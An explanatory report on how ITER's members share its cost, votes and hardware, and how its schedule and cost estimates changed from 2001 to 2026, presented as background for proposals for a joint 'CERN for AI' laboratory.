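# Governance and cost record of ITER, the International Space Station and other multinational megaprojects, and what it implies for a joint AI laboratory

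## How governments share the cost and control of a large project

A megaproject costs a billion dollars or more and takes years to build. Most belong to one country or company, but a few belong to several governments, which share the cost, divide the work among their industries and decide jointly how to run the project. The best known are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva; the International Space Station; and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in the south of France. European governments have also jointly developed rockets, combat aircraft and research facilities.

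Several writers have proposed a joint AI laboratory, where governments would together develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists proposals for a "CERN for AI" going back to 2019 and names CERN, the space station and ITER as the models. The comparison rests mostly on capital cost. Each of the three was too expensive for a university and sometimes for a country, and the computing clusters behind frontier models are becoming too expensive as well. Sastry and colleagues also note that all three projects brought geopolitical rivals together. They are much less confident about control, and see no widespread agreement on how such a laboratory would govern itself. What happened to the three projects' budgets, schedules and membership is therefore relevant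 to any proposal that uses them as models.

### Why governments build together

The most obvious reason for governments to share a large project is its cost. The OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), which draws on surveys of facility managers and public funders, reports that new facilities in physics, space science and astronomy routinely cost billions of euros to build, and sometimes tens of billions. Many funders told the OECD that they were reaching the limit of what they could support. Governments also share projects to combine expertise. A country that is good at superconducting magnets may have no firm that can make the vacuum chamber around them, and a partnership lets each country supply what it does well.

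The OECD observes that governments sometimes choose a form of collaboration that they know is not the cheapest, because they want a working relationship with another country. This makes it harder to judge later whether the project was good value for money, since part of the benefit to members is diplomatic and does not appear in any budget.

An international agreement should also make it harder for a government to cancel a project in a bad budget year than if it answered only to its own parliament. The evidence for this in the OECD's work is indirect. Facilities with a single main funder are simpler to run, but they are at risk if that funder's priorities change, and ITER's founding agreement has a clause against quitting during construction. The drawback is that a partner with a small share depends on what the large partners decide, which is why the Canadian Space Agency told the OECD that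 it has to be especially careful about which projects it joins.

### Who decides

Suppose five governments pay 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 percent of a project's cost and must choose a voting rule. Under unanimity, a member that pays 10 percent can block any decision. Under a simple majority with one vote each, one 20-percent member and the two 10-percent members can outvote the other two, although they pay only 40 percent of the cost. Weighted voting, which gives members votes in proportion to their contributions, prevents this. The largest payer then needs the support of one 20-percent member or both 10-percent members to pass a decision.

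The members can also accept a lead partner, which manages the whole project and decides when the others do not agree. The United States has roughly this role in the International Space Station. A lead partner can settle disputes quickly, but it may settle them in its own favor.

Real agreements often mix these rules, requiring unanimity on questions that affect each government's budget and a less strict vote on the rest. The founders have to live with their choice for a long time. The OECD warns that changing a voting scheme later is not straightforward, even when it no longer suits the project.

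### How members pay

Members must first agree on what share of the cost each will pay. CERN and the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile, use a formula based on national income. ITER's members negotiated their shares. According to the OECD, such negotiations can be long and delicate because every government wants to be sure of a fair return. The host country usually pays a larger share because it is assumed to benefit most.

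A member can pay its share in cash, which goes into the project's common budget, or in kind, by supplying finished parts, services or staff. According to Fusion for Energy, the body that manages Europe's share of ITER, each party making in-kind contributions signs contracts with its own industry and research organizations, then hands over the components. Each ITER member has a body like Fusion for Energy, called a domestic agency. The ITER Organization, the central body in France, designs the reactor, assembles the delivered parts and will operate the machine.

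Projects differ widely in how much their members contribute in kind rather than in cash. According to the OECD, ITER's members make 80 to 90 percent of their contributions in kind, while ESO runs almost entirely on cash, apart from some instruments. Managers of the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility in Sweden, told the OECD that 35 percent in kind was just about manageable.

Governments like contributing parts instead of cash because the money, jobs and know-how stay at home. Fusion for Energy also mentions that a promise to deliver a magnet does not change with the exchange rate. But the arrangement makes the central managers' work harder. When they need a part by a certain date, they cannot simply pay for overtime or switch suppliers, because the contract is between a foreign agency and a foreign firm. They must also manage the interfaces, which are the points where parts made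 by different suppliers must fit or work together. Every extra supplier tends to add interfaces. If one maker's flange is a few millimeters out, the maker of the neighboring part may have to change a finished design.

Cash contributions let the central organization buy the large, ordinary items that no member wants to make, and respond more easily when something breaks. But much of the money ends up in the host country, where staff and services are closest, and the other members notice this.

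### Who gets the work

Under open competition, the project awards each contract to the best bid, regardless of the bidder's country. Many governments will not pay large sums on those terms. Geographic return, often called juste retour, is a rule that each state's industry receives contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays. Officials track it with a return coefficient, which is a state's share of contract value divided by its share of contributions. A country that pays 20 percent of the budget and whose firms win 15 percent of contract value has a coefficient of 0.75. In joint defense programs, governments more often negotiate each country's workshare, the part of design and production assigned to its industry, before the work begins.

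Payment in kind gives each member an almost perfect guaranteed return, because a member that owes a magnet will normally order it from its own firms. How members pay therefore determines much of who gets the work. Guaranteed returns also make it difficult to bring in new partners. The OECD notes that a project short of funds may look for another partner after it has promised nearly all the contracts to existing members.

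An expert group with members from CERN, ITER and the European Space Agency argued in the European Commission's *Cost control and management issues of global research infrastructures* (2010) that industrial return and in-kind contributions can raise costs and cause delays. Where political aims and technical needs diverge, these arrangements can lead to poorer technical choices and unnecessary interfaces. The group's members had run such facilities, and the mechanism is plausible. But the group did not quantify the effect, and it identified late design changes after approval as the most significant reason for past cost increases and delays. Such changes can also affect purely national projects.

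### How to read a cost figure

A cost overrun is cost above a stated estimate, in stated prices and for a stated scope. Newspaper figures often leave out at least one of the three.

A project usually has several estimates. A baseline is the approved schedule and budget against which later delay and overrun are measured, and governments can approve a new one. If they approve a project at 1,000 million euros, re-approve it halfway through at 1,500 million and finish it for 1,600 million, the final cost, called the outturn, is 60 percent above the first baseline and 7 percent above the second. Both percentages are correct, but a project office will tend to quote the smaller one.

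At 3 percent annual inflation, something that cost 1,000 million euros at the start of a decade costs about 1,340 million at the end, even without mismanagement. Comparing two cost figures therefore means little unless both are in the same year's prices.

Most of the confusion about project costs comes from what the totals include. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (Adolphsen, Barone and colleagues, 2013) put the construction cost of a proposed machine for colliding electrons with positrons at 7.78 billion units, each worth one US dollar of January 2012. That total excludes the detectors, which the machine would need to do any physics, as well as earlier research and design, land, taxes, inflation during construction, any contingency reserve, and the overhead of managing in-kind contributions. The report lists laboratory staff time separately, at 22.6 million hours,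 or about 13,000 working years. Running the collider would cost a further 390 million units a year, so twenty years of operation would cost about as much as the construction total. For a space station, it also matters whether the total includes launches.

Adolphsen and colleagues openly explain that they wanted the barest figure that any funding agency would recognize, so that each country could add the items its own rules require. They describe the estimate as a median, with even odds that the real cost would be higher. To be 84 percent confident of covering the real cost, one would have to add 26 percent. That margin allows only for errors in the prices, not for technical failure, delay or the risks specific to in-kind projects.

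In its terms of reference for the 2010 expert group, the European Commission complained that countries estimate costs in different ways and leave out relevant items such as contingencies and inflation. It said this led to long negotiations, misunderstandings and "almost inevitable cost over-runs once construction starts".

### Why in-kind projects have no single total

When members contribute parts, they need a way to compare the value of, say, a Japanese magnet and a Russian power supply. They use a unit of account, a notional currency that fixes the credit a member earns for a part, whatever the part costs to make. ITER's unit equaled 1,000 US dollars in January 1989, and the project converts it to euros each year with an inflation index. The rate was 1,552 euros per unit in 2010, and the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) gives a rate of 2,082 euros for 2024. Dulon (2011),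 in *Money talks*, reported a construction ceiling of 4.7 million units, which came to 7.3 billion euros at the 2010 rate. The same ceiling comes to 9.8 billion euros at the 2024 rate, an increase that reflects the inflation adjustment and not a cost overrun.

Converting costs between countries is a bigger problem. The linear collider's planners used purchasing-power rates, which compare what similar goods cost in different places, because market exchange rates fluctuate with capital flows. By their January 2012 figures, machinery worth 100 million units would cost 12.7 billion yen to make in Japan. At the market rate, that was about 166 million dollars, so a part made on budget in Japan could appear two-thirds over budget in dollars.

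This is why nobody can say exactly what ITER costs. On an older public page about its costs, the ITER Organization took Europe's estimate for its own share of construction, 6.6 billion euros, and scaled it up to about 13 billion for all seven members. That is what construction would cost if European factories made everything, which they do not.

### A part credited at 100 that costs 160

The numbers in this example are invented. Five governments agree to build a machine valued at 1,000 units, and for simplicity one unit is a million euros. They will pay 200 units in cash to a central body and supply the other 800 as parts. Country A, one of the five, agrees to supply a large magnet, which the governments value at 100 units.

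Country A's domestic agency hires a local firm to build the magnet for 105. The first casting cracks. The central body then moves a row of bolts so the magnet will fit a neighboring part, and the firm charges for the change. By the time the magnet passes its last test, Country A has paid 160. The central body inspects it, accepts it and credits Country A with 100.

| | Central accounts | Country A's accounts |
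|---|---|---|
| Agreed value of the magnet | 100 | 100 |
| Amount recorded on delivery | 100 | 160 |
| Overrun | 0 | 60 |

If every contributed part overran by the same proportion, the 800 units of parts would cost their makers 1,280. With the 200 in cash, the machine would cost 1,480, or 48 percent more than planned, but the central accounts would still show 1,000. The accounts can also overstate costs. If Country A had made the magnet for 80, it would still have received a credit of 100.

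The ITER Organization records the parts that members supply at values the members have agreed on, and releases the credit for them after validating each milestone. This is fair in one respect, because a member that manages its contract badly pays the extra cost itself. But the system was designed to divide obligations among the members, and it is a poor way to measure what the machine costs.

Unlike Country A's overrun, a delay raises the central body's costs. Suppose the magnet also arrives a year late, perhaps because Country A had no reserve and had to ask its parliament for the extra 60. (The OECD found that some governments' rules forbid such reserves.) The central body has to keep its site open and pay its assembly crew for that year, which costs 30 units in cash. Those 30 units appear in the central accounts as overspending by the central body, so someone who read only those accounts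 would conclude that the project was 3 percent over budget and that headquarters was at fault. To find the other 60, they would have to go through Country A's budget, which uses its own currency and its own rules about what counts as a cost.

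## ITER: the treaty, the votes and the division of parts

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets hold hydrogen hot enough for its nuclei to fuse. It should release at least ten times the power used to heat its fuel, which would show that fusion could work as a source of energy.

### From a summit to a site

ITER began as Cold War diplomacy at the Geneva summit of November 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to Ronald Reagan that their countries join others in developing fusion energy. According to the EU's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking*, concept design began in 1988 and engineering design in 1992, and by 2001 the partners had a complete, detailed design.

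Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia started negotiating that November over who would build it. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), China joined in February 2003, the United States rejoined that month after leaving during the design work, and South Korea joined in June. Canada withdrew that December, and India joined two years later.

By then the choice of site had caused the longest delay. Europe wanted Cadarache, in the south of France, and Japan wanted Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. The EU's governments had chosen Cadarache only in November 2003, when they gave Spain, which had offered a rival site, the seat of Europe's domestic agency in return. Europe and Japan needed another eighteen months to agree, and Japan received larger concessions than Spain had for giving up its site.

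Europe got the reactor and the headquarters. In return, it promised to support a Japanese nominee as director-general, the project's chief executive. It let Japanese suppliers provide some of the hardware it had undertaken to supply, equal to about 10 percent of the construction cost, and accepted that Japan would hold more staff posts than its contribution would normally earn. Each side also agreed to put 46 billion yen (339 million euros at the time) into joint fusion research in Japan.

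So before the organization existed, the members had already given up some of their freedom to choose the best candidate and the best supplier. That may have been a reasonable concession, since they probably could not have reached an agreement without it.

### What the Council can decide by vote

The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) contains its full text. Europe's legal member is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

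Under Article 6, the members govern through a Council with up to four representatives from each member. The Council meets twice a year, typically in June and November, according to the ITER Organization's *Governance week* (2026). All seven members must agree to appoint a director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares, admit a new member or settle the main management structure. On most other matters, including the annual budget and senior appointments, they try for consensus first and vote if that fails.

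The agreement left the vote weights to the Council's rules. In the negotiators' draft of those rules, Europe has three votes during construction, every other member has one, and a proposal needs six of the nine. Europe can therefore pass a decision with any three partners, or block one with a single ally. The other six members can outvote Europe if they all vote together, although Europe pays nearly half the cost. The European Commission described the weights as respecting contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member".

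Some Council decisions that do not need unanimity still need the consent of particular members. The Council can move a component from one member to another only if the members concerned agree. It also needs the host's agreement on all safety and licensing matters, because ITER is a nuclear installation under French law.

The ITER Council has sometimes reached unanimity quickly. Director-general Bernard Bigot died in May 2022, and the Council unanimously chose Pietro Barabaschi to succeed him that September, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Fusion veteran Barabaschi selected as ITER director general* (2022). In June 2026 the Council rewrote the staff rules to make redundancies quicker and cheaper, which also required the agreement of all seven members. The new rules took effect within a week, as the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie complained in *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization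 (IO) in July 2026* (2026). Every member needed a new director-general and stood to save money from the rule change, whereas unanimity is harder to reach on a proposal that costs one member more than the others.

The director-general has limited power. Under Article 7 he runs the staff, is responsible for safety and must ensure that components are fit for use, but the Council appoints his senior colleagues. The draft financial rules of 2006 would also have required him to get the Council's prior approval for any contract above 500,000 euros after a full competitive tender, or above 100,000 euros after a limited one. Article 7 also requires him to recruit on qualifications while taking into account an adequate spread of posts among the members relative to their contributions. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but under the draft staff rules the members would have seconded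 about half of them.

The agreement provides for an independent review of management every two years. Claessens (2020), in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*, quotes the summary of the harsh 2013 review, in which the reviewers complained of protracted debates and found that "key decisions lacked ownership". In the passage he quotes, they blamed an academic culture inside the ITER Organization and did not mention the voting rules. The culture and the voting rules could be connected, since a manager who has to consider nationality when filling posts has less freedom to change a culture, but the summary does not prove this.

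### Who pays and who builds

Europe pays five elevenths of the construction cost and each of the other six members pays one eleventh, or about the 45.6 and 9.1 percent that Nuclear Engineering International reports. The members had originally agreed that Europe would pay 50 percent and the others 10 percent each, which adds up to 110 percent. Those shares would have totaled 100 percent for the six parties that settled the site in June 2005, so the excess probably arose when India joined that December. The negotiators scaled the shares down to fit the estimate of 3.58 million units of account and kept the extra 10 percent as a reserve that the Council could release only by unanimous vote.

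They then divided the hardware into about 90 packages and assigned nearly all of them to members. Members were to supply about 89 percent of the hardware, by value, in kind, and a central fund would buy the remaining 11 percent. The common statement that nine-tenths of ITER comes in kind is based on this split, which covers only hardware. When central staff and research are included, the Commission puts the in-kind share at "more than 80%", counting seconded staff as a contribution in kind.

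The effect of the site deal shows up clearly in the division of this hardware. The negotiators gave the ratio as about four for Europe, two for Japan and one for each of the rest. Set against the cost shares, that gives the following return coefficients:

| | Share of construction cost | Share of hardware supplied by members | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45% | 36% | 0.8 |
| Japan | 9% | 18% | 2.0 |
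| Each of the other five | 9% | 9% | 1.0 |

Japan's industry thus received twice the work that its government's contribution would have earned. For example, Japan is responsible for procuring all 19 steel cases for the toroidal field coils, the huge D-shaped magnets that surround the vessel, but Europe pays for ten of them, according to the ITER Organization's *Signature time in Monaco*. Europe's remaining work was also less technically advanced than the table suggests. By the negotiators' valuation, about two-fifths of it was concrete and steel-framed buildings, which the host was best placed to put up.

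### Why members wanted a piece of every technology

The members said they had several aims in dividing the parts, including technical feasibility, lower risk and clear responsibilities. They also said they took account of each party's "capabilities and priorities". Six members shared the first wall, the panels that face the hot fuel. Six also shared the conductor for the toroidal field coils, and four shared the microwave sources that heat the fuel. It is hard to see how sharing the first wall among six members makes responsibilities clearer, and the members' priorities explain the split better.

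Governments probably joined ITER to learn how to build fusion reactors. Under Article 10, members share the knowledge they generate widely and on equal terms, so a country that made no parts would still get the physics results and many of the drawings. But its companies would not have learned to wind a 300-tonne superconducting coil, a skill usually learned through practice and a few failed attempts. A member that only poured concrete would have had little relevant experience when designing its own power plant.

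The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. The Council of the European Union also asked Europe's domestic agency to prepare for a demonstration reactor, and hoped that this would make European industry more competitive. China is the most striking example of a member catching up. In *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), an interview with the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, ITER's deputy director-general Alain Bécoulet recalled that China had started with extremely small laboratories and very little know-how. He now counts it among the world leaders in fusion, and singles out its superconductors, cables and magnets for ITER. But he also credits China's own massive investment and its training of specialists, so the interview cannot show how much of China's progress came from making ITER's parts.

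Sharing the technology among ITER's members meant that more parts made in different places had to fit together. The divertor, the exhaust system at the bottom of the vessel, has 54 large cassettes. Japan makes their outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the cassette bodies, and Russia the domes, according to Barabaschi, in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*. A consortium assembles and tests all of these at a site in China before sending them to France. Some surfaces must be accurate to a quarter of a millimeter over a component 1.5 meters long, or their edges could melt.

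The negotiators saw the danger and agreed that the ITER Organization should buy packages that needed strong design integration or on-site installation. They also gave it the central control system and much of the assembly work. For some shared packages that mattered for safety, they wanted a prime contractor or a consortium to keep the pieces consistent. The most complicated components were still divided among several parties.

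### One part, from arrangement to credit

Under Article 8, each member normally delivers its contributions through its domestic agency. According to the ITER Organization, each agency has its own staff and budget. For each in-kind contribution, the agency and the ITER Organization first sign a procurement arrangement that sets the specifications, milestones and credit.

One such arrangement, from November 2012, covers two American instruments for measuring the plasma and equatorial port 9, an assembly that carries instruments through the wall of the reactor vessel. *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) puts their combined value at about 4,455 units, or about $4.5 million at 1989 prices.

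After signing, the domestic agency chooses a supplier. The ITER Organization helps assess the bids and monitors the work, partly through field teams that Article 13 allows it to station in each member's territory. But only the agency has a contract with the supplier.

At each milestone the agency sends a request for credit, with evidence, and the ITER Organization has 45 days to answer before the request counts as approved. If the Organization refuses, the agency has 30 days to submit a recovery plan.

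The agency then ships the finished items to France, and Europe, as host, pays for the last stretch from the port of Marseille or the nearby airport. The ITER Organization inspects the items and takes ownership after a preliminary acceptance. Further tests follow before and after installation. For up to two years, or until the reactor's first plasma if that comes sooner, the agency must repair or replace any item with a manufacturing fault free of charge. The final credit note ends the arrangement.

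The arrangement also lets the ITER Organization ask the agency to hold back a delivery if the site is not ready. The agency must then store the goods free for 60 days. After that, the two have to agree on how much of the storage cost the ITER Organization will repay.

By the end of 2024, members had earned about 1.81 million units of credit (ITER Organization, 2025). Japan had earned about a fifth of the total. The United States had earned less than two-thirds as much as South Korea, although the two took on roughly equal amounts of hardware in 2006. The gap does not necessarily mean the United States was behind, because some components are installed later than others.

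### What a design change requires

Port 9 has to hold the two American instruments and a European camera system, which comes under a different arrangement. Suppose engineers at the ITER Organization discover that the camera needs a few more centimeters of space. If the organization had bought both the camera and the port itself, it would negotiate a change with the maker of each.

Because the ITER Organization holds neither supply contract, it needs four agreements to make the change, where a central buyer would need two. It first puts the change through a formal procedure, which *Annex A to Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) lists among the documents that apply to the American agency. It then needs the agency's written agreement, because the arrangement fixes the version of every reference document on the day of signing. The agency has to renegotiate with its supplier.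 The European side goes through the same two steps. A delay in any of the four agreements can hold up the rest.

Someone then has to pay for the change. Under the 2006 understandings, the ITER Organization values each change in units of account and tries to balance each member's changes over time. Under the draft financial rules, a member that expected a large extra cost could ask the Council for a remedy, but had to prove the cost and show that it could not absorb it. Between Council meetings, which could be months apart, the chair could circulate a proposal for an answer within thirty days, but a single objection would stop it.

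If the two sides still disagree, Article 25 provides for consultation and then mediation, normally by the chair of the Council. The mediation must begin within 30 days of a request and end within 60 days after that, but it produces only a recommendation. The two sides can also go to arbitration if both agree. Nobody can compel a member to accept a ruling, so in practice the director-general depends on the member's goodwill and on pressure from the other governments.

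The negotiators provided three ways around the problem. An agency can let the ITER Organization direct the supplier's technical work, stop that work and release payments, or it can hand over the whole procurement and the money for it. An agency that cannot deliver and cannot agree on a recovery plan must pay for the ITER Organization to buy the part. But the first two options require the agency's consent, and the third would be hard to enforce against a government that refused.

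ITER routinely changes finished agreements. The ITER Organization explained in its annual report for 2020 that it adjusts the credit figures every year for refinements to the arrangements and for extra investments resulting from change requests.

### Superconducting strand

The division of work did not cause trouble everywhere. Much of ITER's magnet system depends on niobium-tin strand. Niobium-tin is a compound that carries very large currents without resistance when cold enough. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes of the strand a year, and at that rate the project would have waited more than 45 years for its supply.

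The domestic agencies of China, Europe, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States ordered strand from nine suppliers. Barabaschi reports that the suppliers delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, with output peaking at 100 tonnes a year. Another 13 suppliers, helped by more than 30 subcontractors, turned the strand into cable and put it into metal jackets. Laboratories in several countries checked the quality. The finished lengths then went to magnet factories on three continents.

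Here it was useful that so many governments wanted their own industry. A single buyer looking for the cheapest strand would probably have chosen fewer firms, which would have had to expand much more. Instead, six governments paid for new capacity in parallel, and the failure of one plant would not have stopped the others.

Strand is also unusually easy to share. One factory's output can replace another's if both meet the specification, and a laboratory can test a sample without waiting for other parts. A section of the reactor vessel, by contrast, has to fit the sections on either side of it, so one supplier's error creates problems for the suppliers of the adjoining sections. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), Europe delivered its last section only in October 2026, nearly twenty years after the signing.

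The agencies also had some freedom in how they bought the magnets. Europe used three groups of companies for its ten toroidal field coils, each handling a different phase of production. Japan used two suppliers for its nine coils of the same design, and each managed the entire production chain. Europe ordered one of its ring-shaped poloidal field coils from China, so a member did not always have to use its own industry to make the parts it was responsible for supplying.

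All the superconducting magnets were complete by 2025, about 17 years after conductor production began. Barabaschi, who runs the project, counts this among its biggest successes. He doesn't say what the strand cost the six members, so it is unclear how much extra they paid for having nine suppliers instead of two or three.

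## ITER: schedule and cost from 2001 to 2026

ITER was scheduled to run for the first time in 2025, but by then its managers had moved the start to 2034. Its members finished the magnets in 2025, when welders were rebuilding the edges of the steel vessel that the magnets surround.

### Four schedules

ITER has had four main plans. The most important date in each is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, because the machine can release ten times the power used to heat its fuel only with that mixture.

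| Year of plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Cost estimate | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, using the 2001 design | 2016 | — | 3.58 million units of account, then about €5 billion | 1989 dollars, adjusted for inflation |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | Up to 4.7 million units, or €7.3 billion | Unit of account at its 2010 rate |
| 2016 | 2025 (brief test) | 2035 | Usually quoted as about €22 billion | Rarely stated |
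| 2024 | 2034 (research) | 2039 | About €5 billion more | Rarely stated |

The partners finished the design in 2001 and spent the next five years negotiating the site and the treaty. The planned date for first operation has slipped by 18 years since 2006, and the date for deuterium-tritium operation has slipped by 12 years since 2010.

For long periods, ITER's own leaders did not believe its schedule. Science (2014) reported that the official start date had slipped from 2016 to 2018 and then to 2020, and that few people took 2020 seriously. "We don't have a realistic, believable, very high quality schedule," said Bob Iotti, the nuclear engineer who chaired the Council.

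The same thing happened after 2020, when ITER went more than three and a half years without a usable baseline. According to the ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024), the project had said since October 2020 that it could not start in 2025. Hoist Magazine's *ITER evaluates progress of construction, manufacturing & assembly* reported that the Council asked for an updated plan by June 2022 and still wanted fusion power in 2035. The managers submitted the new plan, Baseline 2024, in June 2024.

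The governments have accepted the new dates more readily than the costs. In November 2024 the Council supported the plan's "overall approach", according to the ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council Meeting* (2024). Barabaschi wrote in 2025 that the Council had approved the project's costs only to the end of 2028, and that even that approval still needed the consent of the members' governments.

### Why "first plasma" and "research operation" are different milestones

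Newspapers often describe ITER's latest delay as nine years, from 2025 to 2034. But those two dates refer to different events.

A tokamak drives an electric current through a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. Under the 2016 plan, ITER's operators would have produced a brief plasma in 2025, using only ordinary hydrogen and a current of 100,000 amperes, compared with ITER's full current of 15 million. Important parts, including the divertor and the shield blocks that protect the vessel, would not have been ready, so ITER would have needed four more stages of assembly and operation to reach full current in 2033. The ITER Organization now says the 2025 test would have had "relatively minimal scientific value".

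Baseline 2024 drops the early test. Crews will install the divertor and shield blocks before the machine starts, along with a temporary inner wall that has no cooling water to leak. Operators will then spend 27 months on research with hydrogen and deuterium. A fairer comparison uses milestones that appear in both plans:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | Baseline 2024 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium-deuterium fusion | About 2035 | 2035 | About none |
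| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

This comparison is flattering in some respects. It measures the new plan against dates from an old one that was no longer feasible by 2020, and it leaves out the end of the project. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical and financial risks* reports that, according to the EU's auditors, the end moved from 2042 to 2059. The auditors also say the end of assembly moved from 2025 to 2035, although the old plan scheduled a good deal of assembly after 2025. Barabaschi expects ITER to reach its main goal, a tenfold power gain, in 2044.

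### What ITER costs

ITER's construction estimate rose by 31 percent between 2006 and 2010, from 3.58 million to 4.7 million units of account. The rise is 19 percent if the 10 percent reserve is added to the 2006 figure.

By 2014, ITER's estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to *Science*. A total based on actual spending can grow much faster than one in units of account, which leave out members' overspending.

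Percentages are just as easy to misread. Research Professional News (2018) reported that ITER's construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82 percent, since 2010. That percentage almost certainly describes Europe's bill rather than the whole project's, because it implies a starting figure of a little over €6 billion, close to the €6.6 billion that Europe once estimated for its own share.

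The most commonly cited total for the whole project is €22 billion. The trade news service NucNet was still using it in November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The figure was circulating well before 2024, so it probably excludes the roughly €5 billion that the new baseline added.

Some of the €5 billion pays for a larger project, so that part is not an overrun. Baseline 2024 triples the planned microwave heating from 20 to 60 megawatts, replaces the beryllium on the inner wall with tungsten and adds the temporary wall.

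The European Court of Auditors put the cost to Europe alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, an increase of €4.2 billion, or 19 percent. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the auditors doubted whether the EU could finance its commitments. They still approved the 2024 accounts of Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings and detects one major risk area* (2025). The approval means that the agency recorded its spending properly, but it is little evidence of whether the spending was too high. The auditors criticised the agency for not tracking the legal, technical and financial risks created by the 2024 changes. The European Commission published an interim evaluation of the EU decision that governs the agency, COM(2026) 528, on 1 October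 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación intermedia Empresa Común Europea para el ITER* (2026).

An earlier Commission estimate put Europe's cost at €15 billion. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament, that figure ran to 2035 and covered only Euratom's budget, with France and other European states paying extra. The €15 billion and €25.8 billion figures therefore cover different things, and the 72 percent difference between them does not measure a cost overrun.

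### Why multiplying one member's bill misleads

Since each member owes a fixed share of construction, one member's costs give a rough estimate of the total. In 2014, estimates of the American share ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The United States owes one eleventh, which implies a total of $43 billion to $72 billion. Europe owes five elevenths, and its €25.8 billion implies a total of about €57 billion. All of these totals are far above €22 billion.

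One eleventh is the American share of the agreed value of the work, which can differ from the American share of actual spending. If two members each supply a part credited at 100, and one spends 250 making it while the other spends 80, they spend 330 in total. Doubling the first member's spending would give 500. Multiplying the American figure by eleven similarly assumes that China, India and South Korea pay American prices and have American overruns.

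National totals also include costs that other members don't share. The Commission's €15 billion covered Europe's part of ITER "and the associated activities", and Europe had promised to help fund fusion research in Japan as part of the site deal. Each government applies its own rules on inflation and reserves when it calculates its total.

The central figure is likely too low because it leaves out members' overspending. The real cost is probably between €22 billion and €57 billion, and nobody can narrow that range much without going through the accounts of seven governments.

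### The 2013 management assessment

Bill Madia, who had run two American national laboratories, led the harsh 2013 review of ITER's management, the third such review under the treaty. The Council accepted its conclusions and recommendations at a special session on 13 February 2014, then restricted the report to a small number of senior managers and Council members. Iotti told Science that the Council feared outsiders would read it as evidence of a major failure.

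Much of the criticism concerned the Council. The reviewers found that political considerations often swayed its votes and that it acted only when all its members agreed, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The agreement didn't require unanimity on most matters, so the members had apparently chosen to give one another a veto.

The reviewers also found the central management inflexible and top-heavy. This was partly because staff nationalities had to reflect the division of funding. "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties," said Iotti, who also called the antagonism between the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies one of the project's biggest problems. When the two sides disagreed, an agency would sometimes get its government's Council delegates to pressure the central managers.

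Madia's team made 11 recommendations, including having fewer managers and removing one level of management. A source told Science that the team also urged the Council to "accelerate the transition to a new director general". People who had worked closely with the project said that the director general at the time, Osamu Motojima, insisted on consensus and met daily with a group of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure.

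The members acted on some of this. Motojima proposed a reorganization, but the Council was not convinced and endorsed it only temporarily. Bernard Bigot replaced Motojima in March 2015, a few months before Motojima's term ended. Bigot then brought the heads of the domestic agencies onto a joint executive board and obtained a reserve fund to pay for design changes. The Council received a new schedule in 2016, instead of in June 2015 as promised. The treaty's link between funding and staff nationality remained.

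The assessment is the best evidence that ITER's governance slowed it down, because the assessors had access to the people and documents involved. But the organization was only seven years old at the time. Steve Cowley, then head of Britain's main fusion laboratory, pointed out that ITER had to create a project, a design, a laboratory and an institutional culture all at once. A new national laboratory would have had some of the same trouble.

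### The vacuum vessel

The vacuum vessel, which will hold the plasma, will be about 19 meters across and 11 meters high and will weigh around 5,200 tonnes empty. It is also the first barrier against a release of radioactive material, so the French nuclear regulator scrutinizes its welds.

Manufacturers built the vessel in nine sectors, four supplied by South Korea and five by Europe. Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto worked with Fusion for Energy on the last of the European sectors, according to World Nuclear News. On site, crews wrap each sector in a thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the very cold magnets, and attach two of the D-shaped coils. They then lower the module into a pit and will eventually weld it to its neighbors. If inspectors find a fault in the vessel or shield after this stage, crews may have to take the whole module apart.

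Inspectors found two such faults. One was that the bevels, the shaped edges where neighboring sectors meet, had the wrong dimensions. Welders need the gap between sectors to have a nearly constant width. All nine sectors had the problem to some degree, according to the news site Mugglehead.

The other fault was in the cooling pipes on the thermal shields. Testers found three leaks in one part of a shield, and investigators traced them to stress corrosion cracking, in which a chemical attacks metal under tension. The repair teams later had to remove leftover chloride from around the welds. Barabaschi explains that the cracks had spread too far to cut out, so the teams decided to replace the pipes completely.

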